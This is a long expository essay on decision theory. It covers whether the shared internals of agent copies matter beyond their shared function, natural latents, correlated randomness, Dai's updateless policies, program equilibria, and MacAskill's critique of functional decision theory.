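Wentworth hoped to leave logical uncertainty out until much later. A commenter doubted that he could, because simplified models often involve logical uncertainty already. For example, the design of an elaborate machine and the laws of physics may determine which of several chutes a ball drops into, but the calculation may be too long for anyone to carry out. Someone who uses a rough model of the physics to assign a probability to each chute is expressing logical uncertainty.

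Wentworth replied that people mostly use abstractions because they lack data. Someone who hears that there is a tree over there doesn't know its species, size or the direction of its branches. A street map of New York doesn't show potholes. When Wentworth runs a Python script, he doesn't know what the transistors in his machine are doing, because he has never learned the details of the processor's design.

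The commenter answered that the model is the same whether its user never had the details or had them and threw them away. If she threw them away, the remaining uncertainty could be called logical, and the model would be just as useful for planning and for thinking about alternatives. Wentworth didn't accept that the user throws away anything that contradicts her model. He thought an abstract model accurately answers some questions and isn't meant for the others.

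Wentworth's description fits astronomers, who lack data about the insides of distant stars, but it fits his two instances less well. If they know their own source code and everything else about the set-up, they have all the data about structure and lack only the result of a calculation they haven't finished. His reason for caring about shared internals also depends on this ignorance, so the commenter seems to be right that logical uncertainty enters the argument at the start.

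### The view from outside and the view from inside

Another commenter questioned whether one can describe an agent from the outside at all. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard theory of expected utility concerns someone choosing between options with uncertain consequences. To apply it to another person, one has to guess what consequences she expects from each option.

Decision problems have the same feature. If a problem puts you in a room with a $5 bill and a $10 bill on the table, its wording presupposes that you can take either. The commenter thought the puzzle about free will and determinism arises when people ask whether such a description is valid for a physical world that includes no point of view. The commenter preferred to understand physics from a first-person standpoint as well, in terms of what an observer can perceive and what she can bring about by acting.

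Wentworth called this a beautiful vision but said he had largely been trying to get rid of the first person. He was looking for an interpretation of probability that doesn't depend on anyone's perspective, and he hoped to explain utility maximisation as the result of selection processes.

The disagreement matters when we go from Wentworth's model to a decision. An engineer watching the two machines can draw her boxes wherever they give accurate predictions. If the machines run a program that always makes the best choice for the pair, she can treat them as one agent. But an agent on machine 1 that considers defecting has to decide what to imagine about machine 2. It could agree with all the engineer's predictions and still hold machine 2's act fixed in that hypothetical, as causal theorists recommend. Arguing that it shouldn't requires a view about which hypotheticals an agent should use,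 and the definition of a valid abstraction doesn't include one.

### Randomising to separate the copies

Wentworth thinks his definition makes it obvious why an agent would sometimes want to randomise. An agent who wants a description that treats her and her copy as separate agents may need to randomise to make their low-level details independent.

Randomising an act makes the copies' acts independent, but not their programs. If each copy tosses its own coin to choose between two boxes, an observer who sees one result learns nothing about the other. This independence made it worth buying a box in Cooper and colleagues' game. But two machines that toss separate coins can still both be running Alpha, and anyone who reads the program on one will know what is on the other. To make the programs independent as well, each machine would have to choose its program at random.

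### Redundant information and natural latents

Wentworth continued his work on defining abstraction in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, which starts from the idea that a good abstraction captures information that can be recovered from many different places. For example, any small patch of a spinning gear is enough to work out how fast the whole gear is turning. Similarly, much of the information in one person's genome can be recovered from other people's genomes.

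He makes this precise with a procedure that starts with many genomes, discards one, and draws a random replacement from the probability distribution given the remaining genomes. This is repeated many times, with a different genome each time. The information that survives is redundant. He argues that, given this redundant information, the remaining details of parts that are far enough apart are independent, which is the condition for a valid abstraction. He warns that his proofs may contain subtle errors.

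His simplest case is a coin and a written record of how it landed. If either is lost, one can restore it from the other, so the information survives indefinitely. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each restoration loses a little information, until almost nothing of the original result remains. Alpha and Beta are like the coin and an accurate record, because an observer who forgets which program is on machine 1 can find out from machine 2.

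Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the idea a more exact form. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain observations without its being among them. They call a latent variable "natural" for a set of observations if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** the observations are independent of each other given the variable.
- **Redundancy:** one can work out the variable's value from any one of the observations.

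The temperature of a gas roughly satisfies both conditions. One can measure it in any reasonably large region of the gas, and given the temperature, the detailed motions of molecules in distant regions are approximately independent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any variable that satisfies mediation determines every variable that satisfies redundancy, so two natural latents for the same observations must contain the same information.

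If the observations are the programs on the two machines, the natural latent is which program the coin selected. It can be identified from either machine, and knowing it leaves nothing more to learn about either program. The shared function is not a natural latent. It meets the redundancy condition trivially, because it is the same whichever way the coin lands, but it fails the mediation condition, because knowing it doesn't make the programs independent. By Wentworth and Lorell's measure, it misses that condition by one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. Their theorem implies that any variable that makes the programs independent must determine which program the coin selected.

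The result is different if the observations are the machines' acts. Suppose an observer doesn't know whether the function will return "cooperate" or "defect". She can learn the output from either machine, and once she knows it, neither act tells her anything more about the other. The natural latent is now the output of the shared function, which is the variable that a functional agent intervenes on. The latent is therefore the program when the observations are the copies' code, and the function's output when they are the copies' acts. The theory doesn't determine which of these levels an agent should reason at, though an agent whose payoff depends only on acts has a reason to use acts as the observations.

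The conditions can also hold approximately, so they can be applied to near-copies. Suppose the engineer always installs the selected program on machine 1 but installs the wrong one 10% of the time on machine 2. The programs are still independent given the coin's result, but someone who finds Alpha on machine 2 is only 90% sure that the coin landed heads. The redundancy condition then fails by about 0.47 bits. This makes the coin's result a much poorer summary of what the two machines share, although either program is still strong evidence about the other.

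Neither work applies these ideas to decisions. Wentworth and Lorell ask when two observers who make the same predictions can translate each other's concepts. Wentworth's *Abstractions as Redundant Information* lists deterministic computation as an open loophole and logical uncertainty as an extension for later work. An agent deliberating alongside a copy of its own program has to deal with both.

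## Whether shared internals can change the outcome when the function is the same

The objection that payoffs depend only on what the copies do, not on how they decide, can be stated as an argument whose premises each fail in some decision problems.

### The screening-off argument

Suppose an agent and her copy receive the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂. Let L₁ and L₂ stand for everything about how the two machines work inside. The argument runs as follows:

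1. The payoff depends only on the two acts.
2. A single deterministic function, *f*, produces both acts, so they are f(x₁) and f(x₂).
3. The agent knows *f* and both inputs, and has worked out what *f* returns.
4. Learning L₁ and L₂ therefore can't change her beliefs about the acts: P(acts | f, x₁, x₂, L₁, L₂) = P(acts | f, x₁, x₂).
5. It can't change the payoff she expects either.

Once you know the function and the inputs, knowing the internals doesn't help you predict the payoff. For example, if you know that the two calculators both add correctly and have both received 6288 + 1048, you learn nothing more about their answers by opening the cases.

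Oesterheld's observation that choices which never vary show no correlation also applies here. Jonathan Richens, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made the same point in an online discussion of causation. If a deterministic program returns *a* in one place and *b* in another, each with probability 1, then P(a, b) = 1 and P(a) × P(b) = 1, so the outputs are statistically independent.

Richens rejected two programs that print the digits of π as a counterexample, although their outputs change from one moment to the next and always match. He replied that a statistical correlation requires repeated samples from one distribution, and successive digits are not such samples. To correlate the programs in his sense, one would have to toss coins, copy the results and send them to both machines, so that the programs shared a source of randomness in their past.

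Certainty about the copies' outputs removes any correlation between them, whether it comes from a shared function or from shared internals. A functional agent can still decide, because she asks what would be different if the function returned something else, and this doesn't require the outputs to vary. An evidential agent does need some uncertainty about the acts, which can arise because she hasn't finished calculating or because the machines involve chance.

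### An agent who hasn't finished calculating

Facts about internals can matter a lot while an agent is still deciding, because she doesn't know what her own function returns and may not know whether her copy computes the same one.

Suppose the agent thinks her program is equally likely to return "cooperate" or "defect". With probability *s*, her copy uses the same decision routine and therefore makes the same choice. Otherwise it uses a different routine, which she thinks is also equally likely to return either answer, independently of hers.

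- If she cooperates, her copy cooperates with probability *q* = *s* + (1 − *s*)/2.
- If she defects, her copy cooperates with probability *r* = (1 − *s*)/2.

The difference, *q* − *r*, is *s*. This doesn't depend on the even odds, because if the other routine cooperates with probability *c*, both *q* and *r* include (1 − *s*) × *c*, which cancels. The strength of her act as evidence is therefore the probability that the two machines share a routine.

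In the twin dilemma, an evidential agent cooperates once *s* is above 0.001, so a slight suspicion of shared code is enough. The value of *s* matters more when the payoffs are closer. Suppose each machine can pay $3 to have the other receive $10. Paying is worth $10 × *q* − $3 and not paying is worth $10 × *r*, so the agent pays if *s* is above 0.3.

Now suppose an engineer has installed a routine on each machine, picked at random each time from the same ten. The agent starts with *s* at 0.1 and would keep her money. Then she sees that the first line of her copy's code matches hers. She knows that only two of the ten routines begin that way, so *s* rises to 0.5 and she pays. If her copy sees the same about her code and reasons in the same way, each ends up with $7 instead of nothing. Seeing the matching line changed what both machines did, even though she learned nothing from it about whether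 either routine pays.

As with Alice and Bob, the connection disappears when she completes the calculation. If she works out that both routines return "pay", *s* no longer matters and paying looks like a loss of $3. She then has a reason not to pay, even though she has just predicted that she will. Wentworth wanted to avoid this kind of problem in *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*.

In a functional agent's hypotheticals, her act stays connected to her copy's even when her beliefs leave no room for a correlation. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that someone who is almost certain she will take one box in Newcomb's problem, and 99% certain that the box is full, should change her mind and take both. They reply that she can't consider taking both without supposing that her function returns "two boxes", and in that hypothetical the box is probably empty. They compare this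 to supposing that Fermat's Last Theorem is false, in which case one should expect elliptic curves to have different properties too. Because the connection runs through the function, an agent who is sure that her copy computes the same function already treats their acts as changing together, and a matching line of code can't add to that.

An agent may also be unsure which function she is computing. In Yudkowsky and Soares's model of the smoking lesion, the lesion changes how much she likes smoking, so agents with and without it compute different functions. She can't tell by introspection which is hers. She asks what the function of an agent with the lesion should return, and finds that "smoke" is better by *p* × $1,000, where *p* is the probability that she has the lesion and this function controls her act. Whether she has the lesion affects how much the answer is worth to her but not which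 answer is better, since the gain is positive for any *p* above zero.

### Copies that choose at random

The premise that the function is deterministic fails for programs that make random choices. Most of these programs use a pseudorandom generator, which turns a starting number, the seed, into a series of numbers that look random. Two copies with the same seed draw the same numbers, but if their seeds are unrelated, their draws are effectively independent.

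Suppose two copies play a game in which each chooses A or B. Each receives $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. Nothing distinguishes the copies, so both must follow the same rule of choosing A with some probability *p*.

With separate seeds, the copies choose differently with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is highest when *p* is one half, when each copy can expect $5. With a shared seed, they always choose the same option and receive $0, whatever *p* is. Both versions of the game use the same program with the same probabilities, and differ only in the source of the random numbers.

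The same difference matters in the Death in Damascus problem. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a procedure, defended by some causal theorists, in which the agent chooses a city with a pseudorandom generator that he can't predict. He values this as if it gave him about an even chance of survival, but Death can predict the generator, so the agent is certain to die. He still refuses to pay for a truly random coin, because he calculates about the same chance of survival with either.

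Shared randomness isn't always harmful. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) describes two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The taxis share a payoff, which is 2 if they make different trips and 1 if they make the same trip. If identical taxis must follow the same strategy, the best they can do is toss separate fair coins, for an average of 1.5. Assigning each taxi a different trip would get 2.

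In another version, each group is large enough to need both taxis. The payoff is 1 if the taxis go to the same place and 0 if they don't. Tossing separate fair coins is the worst strategy the taxis could share, with an average of 0.5. If we gave the coin-tossing taxis a common seed, they would average 1 in either version, which is worse than with separate coins in the first version and better in the second.

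Sometimes copies shouldn't try to differ. Emmons and colleagues imagine ten robots that receive a payoff of 1 if they all choose *a*, and very slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the rest choose *c*. If each robot randomizes independently, the probability of getting exactly one *b* is at most about 39%, which happens when each chooses *b* one time in ten. So the best shared strategy is for all of them to choose *a*.

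### Which games correlated chance affects

For two agents with two acts each, there is a short formula for the effect of correlated chance. Let *a* be the probability that the agent cooperates, and *b* the probability that her copy does. If their random sources were independent, both would cooperate with probability *ab*. Let the actual probability be *ab* + *k*, where *k* is positive if they tend to match and negative if they tend to differ. Keeping *a* and *b* fixed determines the rest:

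| Agent, copy | Probability |
|---|---|
| C, C | *ab* + *k* |
| C, D | *a*(1 − *b*) − *k* |
| D, C | (1 − *a*)*b* − *k* |
| D, D | (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) + *k* |

Multiplying each probability by the agent's payoff, *u*, and adding them up gives

expected payoff = (payoff with independent sources) + *k* × [u(C,C) + u(D,D) − u(C,D) − u(D,C)]

The bracket compares the payoffs for matching with the payoffs for differing. When it is zero, the correlation makes no difference to the expected payoff as long as each agent's own probabilities stay the same. If both agents toss fair coins, a shared seed makes *k* equal to one quarter:

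| Game | Bracket | Separate coins | Shared seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 each for choosing differently | −20 | $5 | $0 |
| Taxis, small groups | −2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Taxis, large groups | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | 0 | $500,500 | $500,500 |

The bracket is zero in the twin dilemma because the payoff has two separate parts. The agent gets $1,000,000 if her copy cooperates, and $1,000 if she defects. Each part depends on one act, so its average depends only on how probable that act is.

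Suppose that both twins' programs return "cooperate", but a hardware fault reverses each machine's output 10% of the time. The agent's expected payoff is therefore $900,100, whether the faults strike the machines independently or a common power supply makes them strike both at once.

However, what her act is evidence of depends on whether the faults are shared. With separate faults, the expected payoff is $900,000 given that she cooperates and $901,000 given that she defects. With shared faults, it is $1,000,000 given that she cooperates and $1,000 given that she defects. An evidential agent who compared these figures would favour defecting when the faults are separate and cooperating when they are shared.

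The formula shows that correlated errors are irrelevant to an engineer who is deciding whether to connect the machines to one power supply and knows that their programs will stay the same. They can matter in the twin dilemma, though, because the agent is still choosing what to do and so isn't holding her own probabilities fixed. If the correlation changes her choice, it also changes the payoff.

In other games, even the engineer should care whether the machines share internals. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten agents who can each pay $1,000 to vote, and who each receive $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. Suppose each agent is a machine that tries to vote but fails 10% of the time, and pays only when it votes. If the failures are independent, all ten succeed about 35% of the time, and each agent can expect about $348,000. If one cause makes them all fail together, they all succeed 90% of the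 time, and each can expect about $899,000. The correlation matters because the payoff isn't a sum of parts that each depend on only one agent.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, found that the same property of payoffs matters in a more complicated setting. In their games, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs and then acts for her. They study programs that decide by simulating one another. The obvious danger is that the simulations will contain further simulations without end, and they avoid it like this:

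1. A program reads through a list of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below some small threshold.
2. If the count is zero, it acts immediately.
3. Otherwise, it simulates every program, including itself, and gives each simulation the same list with some of the early numbers removed. The simulations therefore have lower counts, and the process ends.
4. It treats the simulated acts as the earlier rounds of a repeated game and responds to them, for instance by punishing a player who defected.

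If all the programs share one list, they can sustain any achievable set of average payoffs in which every player gets more than the others could force her down to, so that no player gains by submitting a different program. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that simulate each other and have only private lists can't sustain every outcome that programs comparing source code can. But a similar positive result holds for private lists when payoffs are "additively separable", meaning that each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on only one player's act. With two players and two acts, payoffs are additively separable exactly when the bracket is zero. Cooper and colleagues' theorem is about which outcomes are stable and doesn't follow from the formula, but in both it matters whether payoffs depend on combinations of acts.

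One of their three-player examples shows what the simulations are for. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect and keep 8. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If all three cooperate, each gets 6. Suppose player 1's program simulates just one of the others and sees player 2 defect. Player 2 might have defected first, or might be punishing player 3 for an earlier defection, so player 1 doesn't know whom to punish. A program that simulates everyone over several rounds can distinguish these cases. Since the payoffs are additively separable, such programs can sustain full cooperation even without shared randomness.

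### Treating seeds and faults as inputs

A functional theorist can reply, as in the earlier game with two boxes for sale, that the random source is an input and that these examples describe the function too loosely. In Cooper and colleagues' definitions, every program is deterministic and receives its random numbers as input. In the $10 game, copies with a shared seed compute the same function on the same input, and copies with separate seeds compute it on different inputs. In both cases, the function and the inputs determine the acts, as the screening-off argument requires.

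The same approach can also account for faults. Two calculators that drop every carry compute a function with an extra input for whether the carrying circuit works. The numbers and the state of the circuit together determine what the calculators display.

The reply works, but only by departing from the ordinary understanding, on which two machines compute the same function if they respond to the same observations with the same acts, or with the same probabilities of each act. To determine what the copies will earn in the $10 game, one also needs to know whether their seeds come from one source, which depends on how someone built or connected the machines. The method also has no natural stopping point, because any internal detail that affects an output can become an input. The claim that internals can't matter once the function is fixed is then true by definition, and an agent can no longer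 use it to work out which details she may ignore.

A finer description also weakens the argument for cooperating. Soares and Levinstein hold that when a functional agent supposes a function has a different output, she supposes that all its instances change together. But if the seed is an input, supposing that the function returns "cooperate" for one seed doesn't determine what it returns for another. If enough details become inputs, no two copies will share an input, and the agent loses her reason for treating their acts as one.

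She can avoid this by supposing a change to the whole mapping from inputs to acts instead of to a single output. Both copies follow that mapping, whatever their seeds. Choosing a policy means making this kind of supposition, and copies can need to do it even when nothing about them is random.

### Numbered copies and the choice of a policy

In 2010, Wei Dai found a problem of this sort in his own updateless decision theory. Someone copies an agent and shows one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy then chooses A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

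People find this problem easy. Dai asked whether an agent can solve it just by considering how one copy's output depends on the other's. In the original version of his theory, copy 1 considers what would follow if its program returned A or B on the input "1". To do this, it needs to know what each output implies about the program's output on the input "2".

Suppose that A on one input implies A on the other. By symmetry, B implies B, so both options seem worth $0 and the agent has no way to get the $10. Suppose instead that A on one input implies B on the other. By symmetry, B implies A, so both options seem worth $10. Copy 1 is indifferent and might as well take A. But copy 2 reasons in the same way and also takes A, so they get nothing.

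Dai's solution was for the program to set its number aside at first and compare complete policies:

| Policy | Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | A | A | $0 |
| BB | B | B | $0 |
| AB | A | B | $10 |
| BA | B | A | $10 |

The last two policies tie for best, and the program selects whichever comes first in its list, here AB. It reads its number only after selecting the policy. Copy 1 then chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and each gets $10.

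McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the procedure formally. The program first calculates, for every mapping *f* from inputs to outputs,

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where the sum runs over the ways events could turn out, *E*. M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to *E* on the supposition that it implements *f*, and U(E) is how much it values *E*. It selects the mapping with the highest total, f\*, and on receiving the input *X* it returns f\*(X). As McAllister observes, the first calculation doesn't depend on any input. Both copies therefore perform exactly the same calculation and reach the same answer, although they go on to act differently.

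The copies must also break the tie in the same way. Suppose, as a variation on Dai's problem, that copy 1's program lists the policies from top to bottom and copy 2's from bottom to top. Copy 1 selects AB and chooses A. Copy 2 selects BA and also chooses A. They get nothing, although each program follows an optimal policy. The order of calculation determines the output here, unlike in the earlier example of Alpha and Beta, where one act was better than the other.

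The two programs in this variation return different acts for the same number, so they compute different functions, and this isn't a case in which internals matter with the function fixed. But it shows that "chooses the policy with the highest expected payoff" can fail to specify a function, and that how the programs search can then affect how the copies should choose. If the agent thinks that her copy lists policies in the same order with probability *s*, relying on the shared ordering earns $10 × *s* on average. Flipping separate fair coins earns $5 on average, so she should rely on the ordering only if *s* is above one half.

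Emmons and colleagues describe a similar use of policies for designers who must write plans before anyone knows each agent's role. If every agent is equally likely to find itself in any role, the choice of a plan is symmetric even when the roles aren't. Each taxi could carry the instruction "take the home group if you start in the north, and the work group if you start in the south". If the taxis start in different places, this plan gets them the payoff of 2 that identical taxis tossing coins can't reach. Emmons and colleagues expect such cases to be common among AI systems that run the same source code or use the same learned parameters.

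They also prove that when all players receive the same payoff, a shared strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no small change adopted by everyone would improve it. No player then gains by departing from it alone. Dai's copies always receive equal amounts, so a causal agent who expects her copy to follow AB has a reason to follow it too. Causal and functional agents who choose policies therefore needn't disagree in such a game, but they do in the twin dilemma, where either twin would gain $1,000 by departing alone from a shared plan to cooperate.

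Dai's solution covers agents with the same code and preferences. He was pessimistic about extending it to agents that differ in both, because the dependence between outputs hadn't been enough to guarantee a good result even for copies of one agent. Yudkowsky and Soares say that choosing policies changes their theory's advice only in some multi-agent problems.

### Payoffs that depend on the code

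The remaining premise is that the payoff depends only on the acts, and it is easy to invent cases where this is false. Suppose two machines share an electrical circuit, and each runs one of two programs that compute the same function. One program does its heaviest work at the start and the other does it at the end. The machines finish safely if they run different programs, but if they run the same one, they draw their maximum power at the same time and trip the breaker, so neither gets paid. The shared internals cause this loss, regardless of what outputs the machines would have returned.

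The other player can also respond to an agent's code. Cooper and colleagues discuss CliqueBot, a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate, but if someone else writes a slightly different version that cooperates only with programs identical to itself, the two versions defect against each other. Rewriting an opponent's code is enough to make CliqueBot defect, even if the rewrite has no effect on what the opponent does.

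A program that simulates its opponent avoids this fragility. It might cooperate with some small probability, and otherwise simulate the other program and copy what it does. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of them cooperates without simulating and the rest copy it. These programs respond the same way to any two opponents that act alike. Cooper and colleagues count this as a practical advantage in settings where programs could respond to each other's code, such as smart contracts or AI agents whose source code other agents can read.

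Yudkowsky and Soares would exclude payoffs for having particular code when comparing decision theories. They informally call a problem "fair" if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in that problem. Anyone can design a problem to penalize followers of a particular theory. A mind reader might pay $1,000,000 to people who follow evidential decision theory, or reward people who always choose the alphabetically first option. The winners' success wouldn't show that they reason well. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard because the predictor responds only to whether the agent will take one box, not to how she decides.

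Their reason for the restriction is that an agent can choose what she does but arguably not which decision procedure she has. This is reasonable for advising someone on which act to choose, since no act would help her if her payoff depended on her code. It is less reasonable for a designer, who chooses the code and may know that other programs will read it.

The restriction to fair problems also limits what functional decision theory's success can prove. In a fair problem, the agent's procedure can affect the outcome only through her behaviour. Even if the theory does best in all fair problems, that isn't evidence that internals never matter, because the restriction excludes problems in which internals matter directly. Whether a problem is fair depends on what counts as behaviour. The two machines on one circuit face an unfair problem if their only behaviour is the answer they return, but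 a fair one if the timing of their power use also counts as behaviour.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no formal test of fairness. One natural candidate counts a problem as fair if any two agents who act alike get the same outcome. Researchers who study agents in mathematical logic call such problems extensional. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* concerns a logical agent that follows a formal version of updateless decision theory and chooses by searching for proofs about what its acts would lead to. On any provably extensional problem, this agent does at least as well as any given rival from the same class of logical agents, provided its proof system is strong enough to prove what the rival does and what outcome it gets.

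Some extensional problems still seem unfair. In the earlier problem, someone punishes anybody who acts as a copy of one particular agent does. That problem is extensional, but the agent who was copied always loses. An agent using the same theory with a stronger proof system can work out what the copy does and act differently, but someone can then build a new problem around a copy of the stronger agent.

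## When two agents count as running the same function

A functional agent assumes that her copy acts as she does because both compute the same function. She therefore has to know which systems compute her function, but MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is often no fact of the matter about which systems do.

### A calculator that reverses the minus sign

MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign country. They are identical except that the foreign one shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. Given 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator displays 7336 and the foreign one displays −7336.

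If people in that country use the minus sign as we do, their machine adds the numbers and then negates the result, so the two machines run different algorithms. If they put the sign in front of positive numbers and leave it off negative ones, their machine just adds the numbers, and only the notation differs. MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which algorithm the foreign machine is running. He draws the same conclusion about a predictor who simulates the agent in Newcomb's problem. On one interpretation of its output, the simulation ran the agent's algorithm and she should take one box, but on another it didn't and she should take both.

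In the comments on the essay, Stuart Armstrong replied that the calculators are clearly isomorphic, meaning that a fixed rule turns each output of one into the matching output of the other. He saw no need to decide whether that makes them the same. If the agent answers in English and her simulation answers in French, she can compare the pair "one box" and "une boîte" with the pair "two boxes" and "deux boîtes", and the first pair is better for her. She and the simulation also differ in weight, speed and power consumption, but those differences would matter only if the problem's outcome depended on them.

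Armstrong's reply works for the calculators. If the sum had been 7000, the foreign machine would have displayed −7000, whatever its minus sign means. Even if we say the machines run different algorithms, the negative of a sum still depends on the sum. But the reply requires a definition of subjunctive dependence broad enough to cover any system whose output we can calculate from the function's output, as Wei Dai allowed when he considered a program that returns only part of what the agent's program returns.

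### Finding the function everywhere

MacAskill's more serious worry is that such rules are too easy to find. On most accounts of physical computation, a system runs an algorithm if some mapping matches its physical states to the algorithm's states. There can be many such mappings, so many systems run many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm, supposing that the algorithm had a different output would mean supposing a different economy. The difference in the economy could easily outweigh the money in the boxes, although it is irrelevant to her choice.

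Suppose an agent cooperates at noon, when a traffic light in another city is green. If we pair green with cooperating and red with defecting, the light matches her choice on this occasion. But if she had faced a different problem at noon and defected, the light would still have been green. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents*, notes that functional theorists say little about what it means to employ a decision algorithm, and treats such algorithms roughly as rules that encode how an agent is disposed to decide. On this interpretation, a mapping must also hold for inputs the system never received. This excludes the traffic light, though it may not exclude every unwanted match.

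Abram Demski, who defends the functional approach, agrees that lenient mappings are one of the main obstacles to a satisfying account. He notes that Bayesians already regard the probabilities in a decision problem as subjective, so what depends on an agent's function might be subjective too. He concedes, though, that less indeterminacy would be better. He also says he needs facts about computation for other reasons. If an organism suffers because of the computation its body carries out, whatever the body is made of, there must be a fact about which computation that is.

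This is a good reply to someone who shares Demski's theory of mind, because MacAskill's argument would make it indeterminate who is in pain. It is less effective against someone who thinks pain depends on biology. Needing such facts also doesn't show that they exist. Even if they do exist, they might be at the wrong level for decision theory, because whether two systems have the same experiences could depend on their intermediate steps, which a functional agent ignores when she compares her options.

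### Equivalence that an agent can test

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, posted in July 2026, proposes a version of the theory that doesn't define when two algorithms are the same. Instead, an agent treats another process as equivalent to her own if she can construct a mapping between them and has evidence that it holds. Let *f* be her function, *g* the other process, and φ a reversible way of relabelling inputs and outputs. The equivalence is

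g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

For the foreign calculator, φ leaves the sums unchanged and reverses the sign of each answer. The mapping can ignore some things, such as what happens if someone jumps on one of the calculators. In a prisoner's dilemma with a copy, it need only imply that both players cooperate or both defect.

The agent decides in four steps:

1. She works out what a causal agent would do and the expected utility of doing it. This is her default.
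2. She looks for mappings between her decision process and other parts of the world. Her evidence can include matching code, tests on many inputs, and randomised trials of a predictor's accuracy.
3. For each mapping, she finds the policy with the highest expected utility. She assumes that the other process follows her policy with probability *p*, the probability that the mapping is true, and otherwise behaves as the causal agent expects.
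4. She acts on the best mapping if it beats the default.

The post's author dismisses the problem of the economy because nobody has proposed a plausible mapping between a brain and the US economy that an agent could exploit. But a false mapping could still mislead an agent if the supposed payoff were large enough. If she thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that her cooperating would add $10 trillion to the economy, the third step would value that chance at $10 million, ten times what cooperation pays in the twin dilemma. To avoid being misled, she must give mappings unsupported by evidence a probability of practically zero.

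The default also causes trouble in the twin dilemma. Let *c* be the probability that the causal forecast gives to the twin's cooperating.

- Defecting, the default, is worth $1,000,000 × *c* + $1,000.
- Cooperating is worth $1,000,000 × (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *c*).

Cooperating is better only if *p* × (1 − *c*) is above 0.001. If she expects her twin to defect, a *p* of just over 0.001 is enough. If she is 99% confident that her twin will cooperate, *p* must be above 0.1. If she is certain of it, she defects even when *p* is 1, so the rule, applied literally, makes her defect once she has worked out that agents like her cooperate. The author describes the choice as one between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and so presumably meant to evaluate defecting with the mapping in place as well. That would restore the threshold of 0.001 for any *c*.

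### Small changes that reverse the advice

MacAskill also objects that the functional theory's advice can change too abruptly. Suppose a physical condition, like the lesion in the smoking case, inclines people to take one box and also causes the opaque box to contain the million. No one is predicting anything, so a functional agent takes both boxes. Now suppose that an examiner sees that the agent has the condition and will therefore take one box, and puts the million in. MacAskill assumes that a functional theorist would now recommend one box, and he finds it arbitrary that the advice should depend so much on how the money gets into the box. The examiner might only half understand what she is doing, or not understand it at all. One could also make the condition itself gradually more like a predictor, until some tiny physical change reversed the advice.

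A commenter who had edited Soares and Levinstein's paper questioned the assumption about the examiner. The condition comes before the agent's decision whether or not anyone looks at it, so in the simplest graph she should take both boxes either way. This seems right if the examiner responds only to the condition and has no model of how the agent decides.

The same commenter replied to the wider objection by saying that good choices often change abruptly. If the price of one hotel rises slowly past the price of another, a guest will switch hotels at a single point. Demski added that choices can also jump under causal decision theory, since an agent who is unsure what causes what can change her choice after a slight change in the odds.

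This reply to MacAskill works if *s*, here the probability that the agent's function determines the prediction, changes smoothly, either because dependence comes in degrees or because the agent is unsure whether it holds and her confidence changes gradually. The advice then changes at 0.001, as in the twin dilemma, and the choice makes little difference near that point. Taking one box is $100 worse when *s* is 0.0009 and $100 better when it is 0.0011, much as the hotels cost nearly the same when the guest switches. But if a process either counts as running the function or doesn't, and the agent is sure which, *s* goes from 0 to 1 in one step. Taking one box then goes from $1,000 worse to $999,000 better, a jump that doesn't occur in the hotel example.

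*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts that the advice can change several times as predictors improve. An agent takes both boxes if the predictor uses only her nationality, and usually does the same if the predictor judges character shrewdly by instinct. She takes one box if the predictor simulates her. But if she can tell when she is in a simulation, she takes one box there and both in reality.

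The advice about the shrewd judge doesn't fit well with the theory's own arithmetic. The author grants that the agent's decision process has a real connection to the judge's prediction, so the agent should take one box if the chance that the prediction follows her choice is above the same 0.001 threshold.

### A predictor who goes by nationality

MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting a choice don't involve running the agent's algorithm. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and English people both, and the predictor might know only where the agent comes from. Or the predictor might know how she has acted before, or might have painted the transparent box her favourite colour so that she will struggle to leave it. A functional agent would apparently take both boxes in all these cases. MacAskill objects that the intuition in favour of taking one box, which was supposed to motivate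 the theory, never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

Armstrong and several other commenters agreed that the agent should take both boxes when the predictor uses only nationality. An English agent can't get the million by taking one box, because her choice doesn't affect anything the predictor looks at. An evidential agent who knows her own nationality and the predictor's method will also take both, as she does when the predictor uses eye colour, so functional reasoning earns no less than evidential reasoning here. The two kinds of agent can choose differently when they know how accurate the predictor is but not how it works, because only the functional agent then has to ask why the predictions are accurate.

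Demski agreed that some of these problems may call for taking both boxes, but he didn't think that basing the prediction on nationality always breaks its connection to the agent's choice. He suggested that there is plausibly a "(logico-causal) reason for the regularity", so when the agent supposes she acts differently, she should suppose that some people like her do too. Suppose she is among the 10% of Scots who read a particular fairy tale as children, and that reading it is connected with why she takes both boxes. If she imagines taking one box, she may have to imagine the other readers doing the same. Demski said this link is much weaker than the link to a simulation, and that a change in the choices of 10% of Scots may not alter the prediction.

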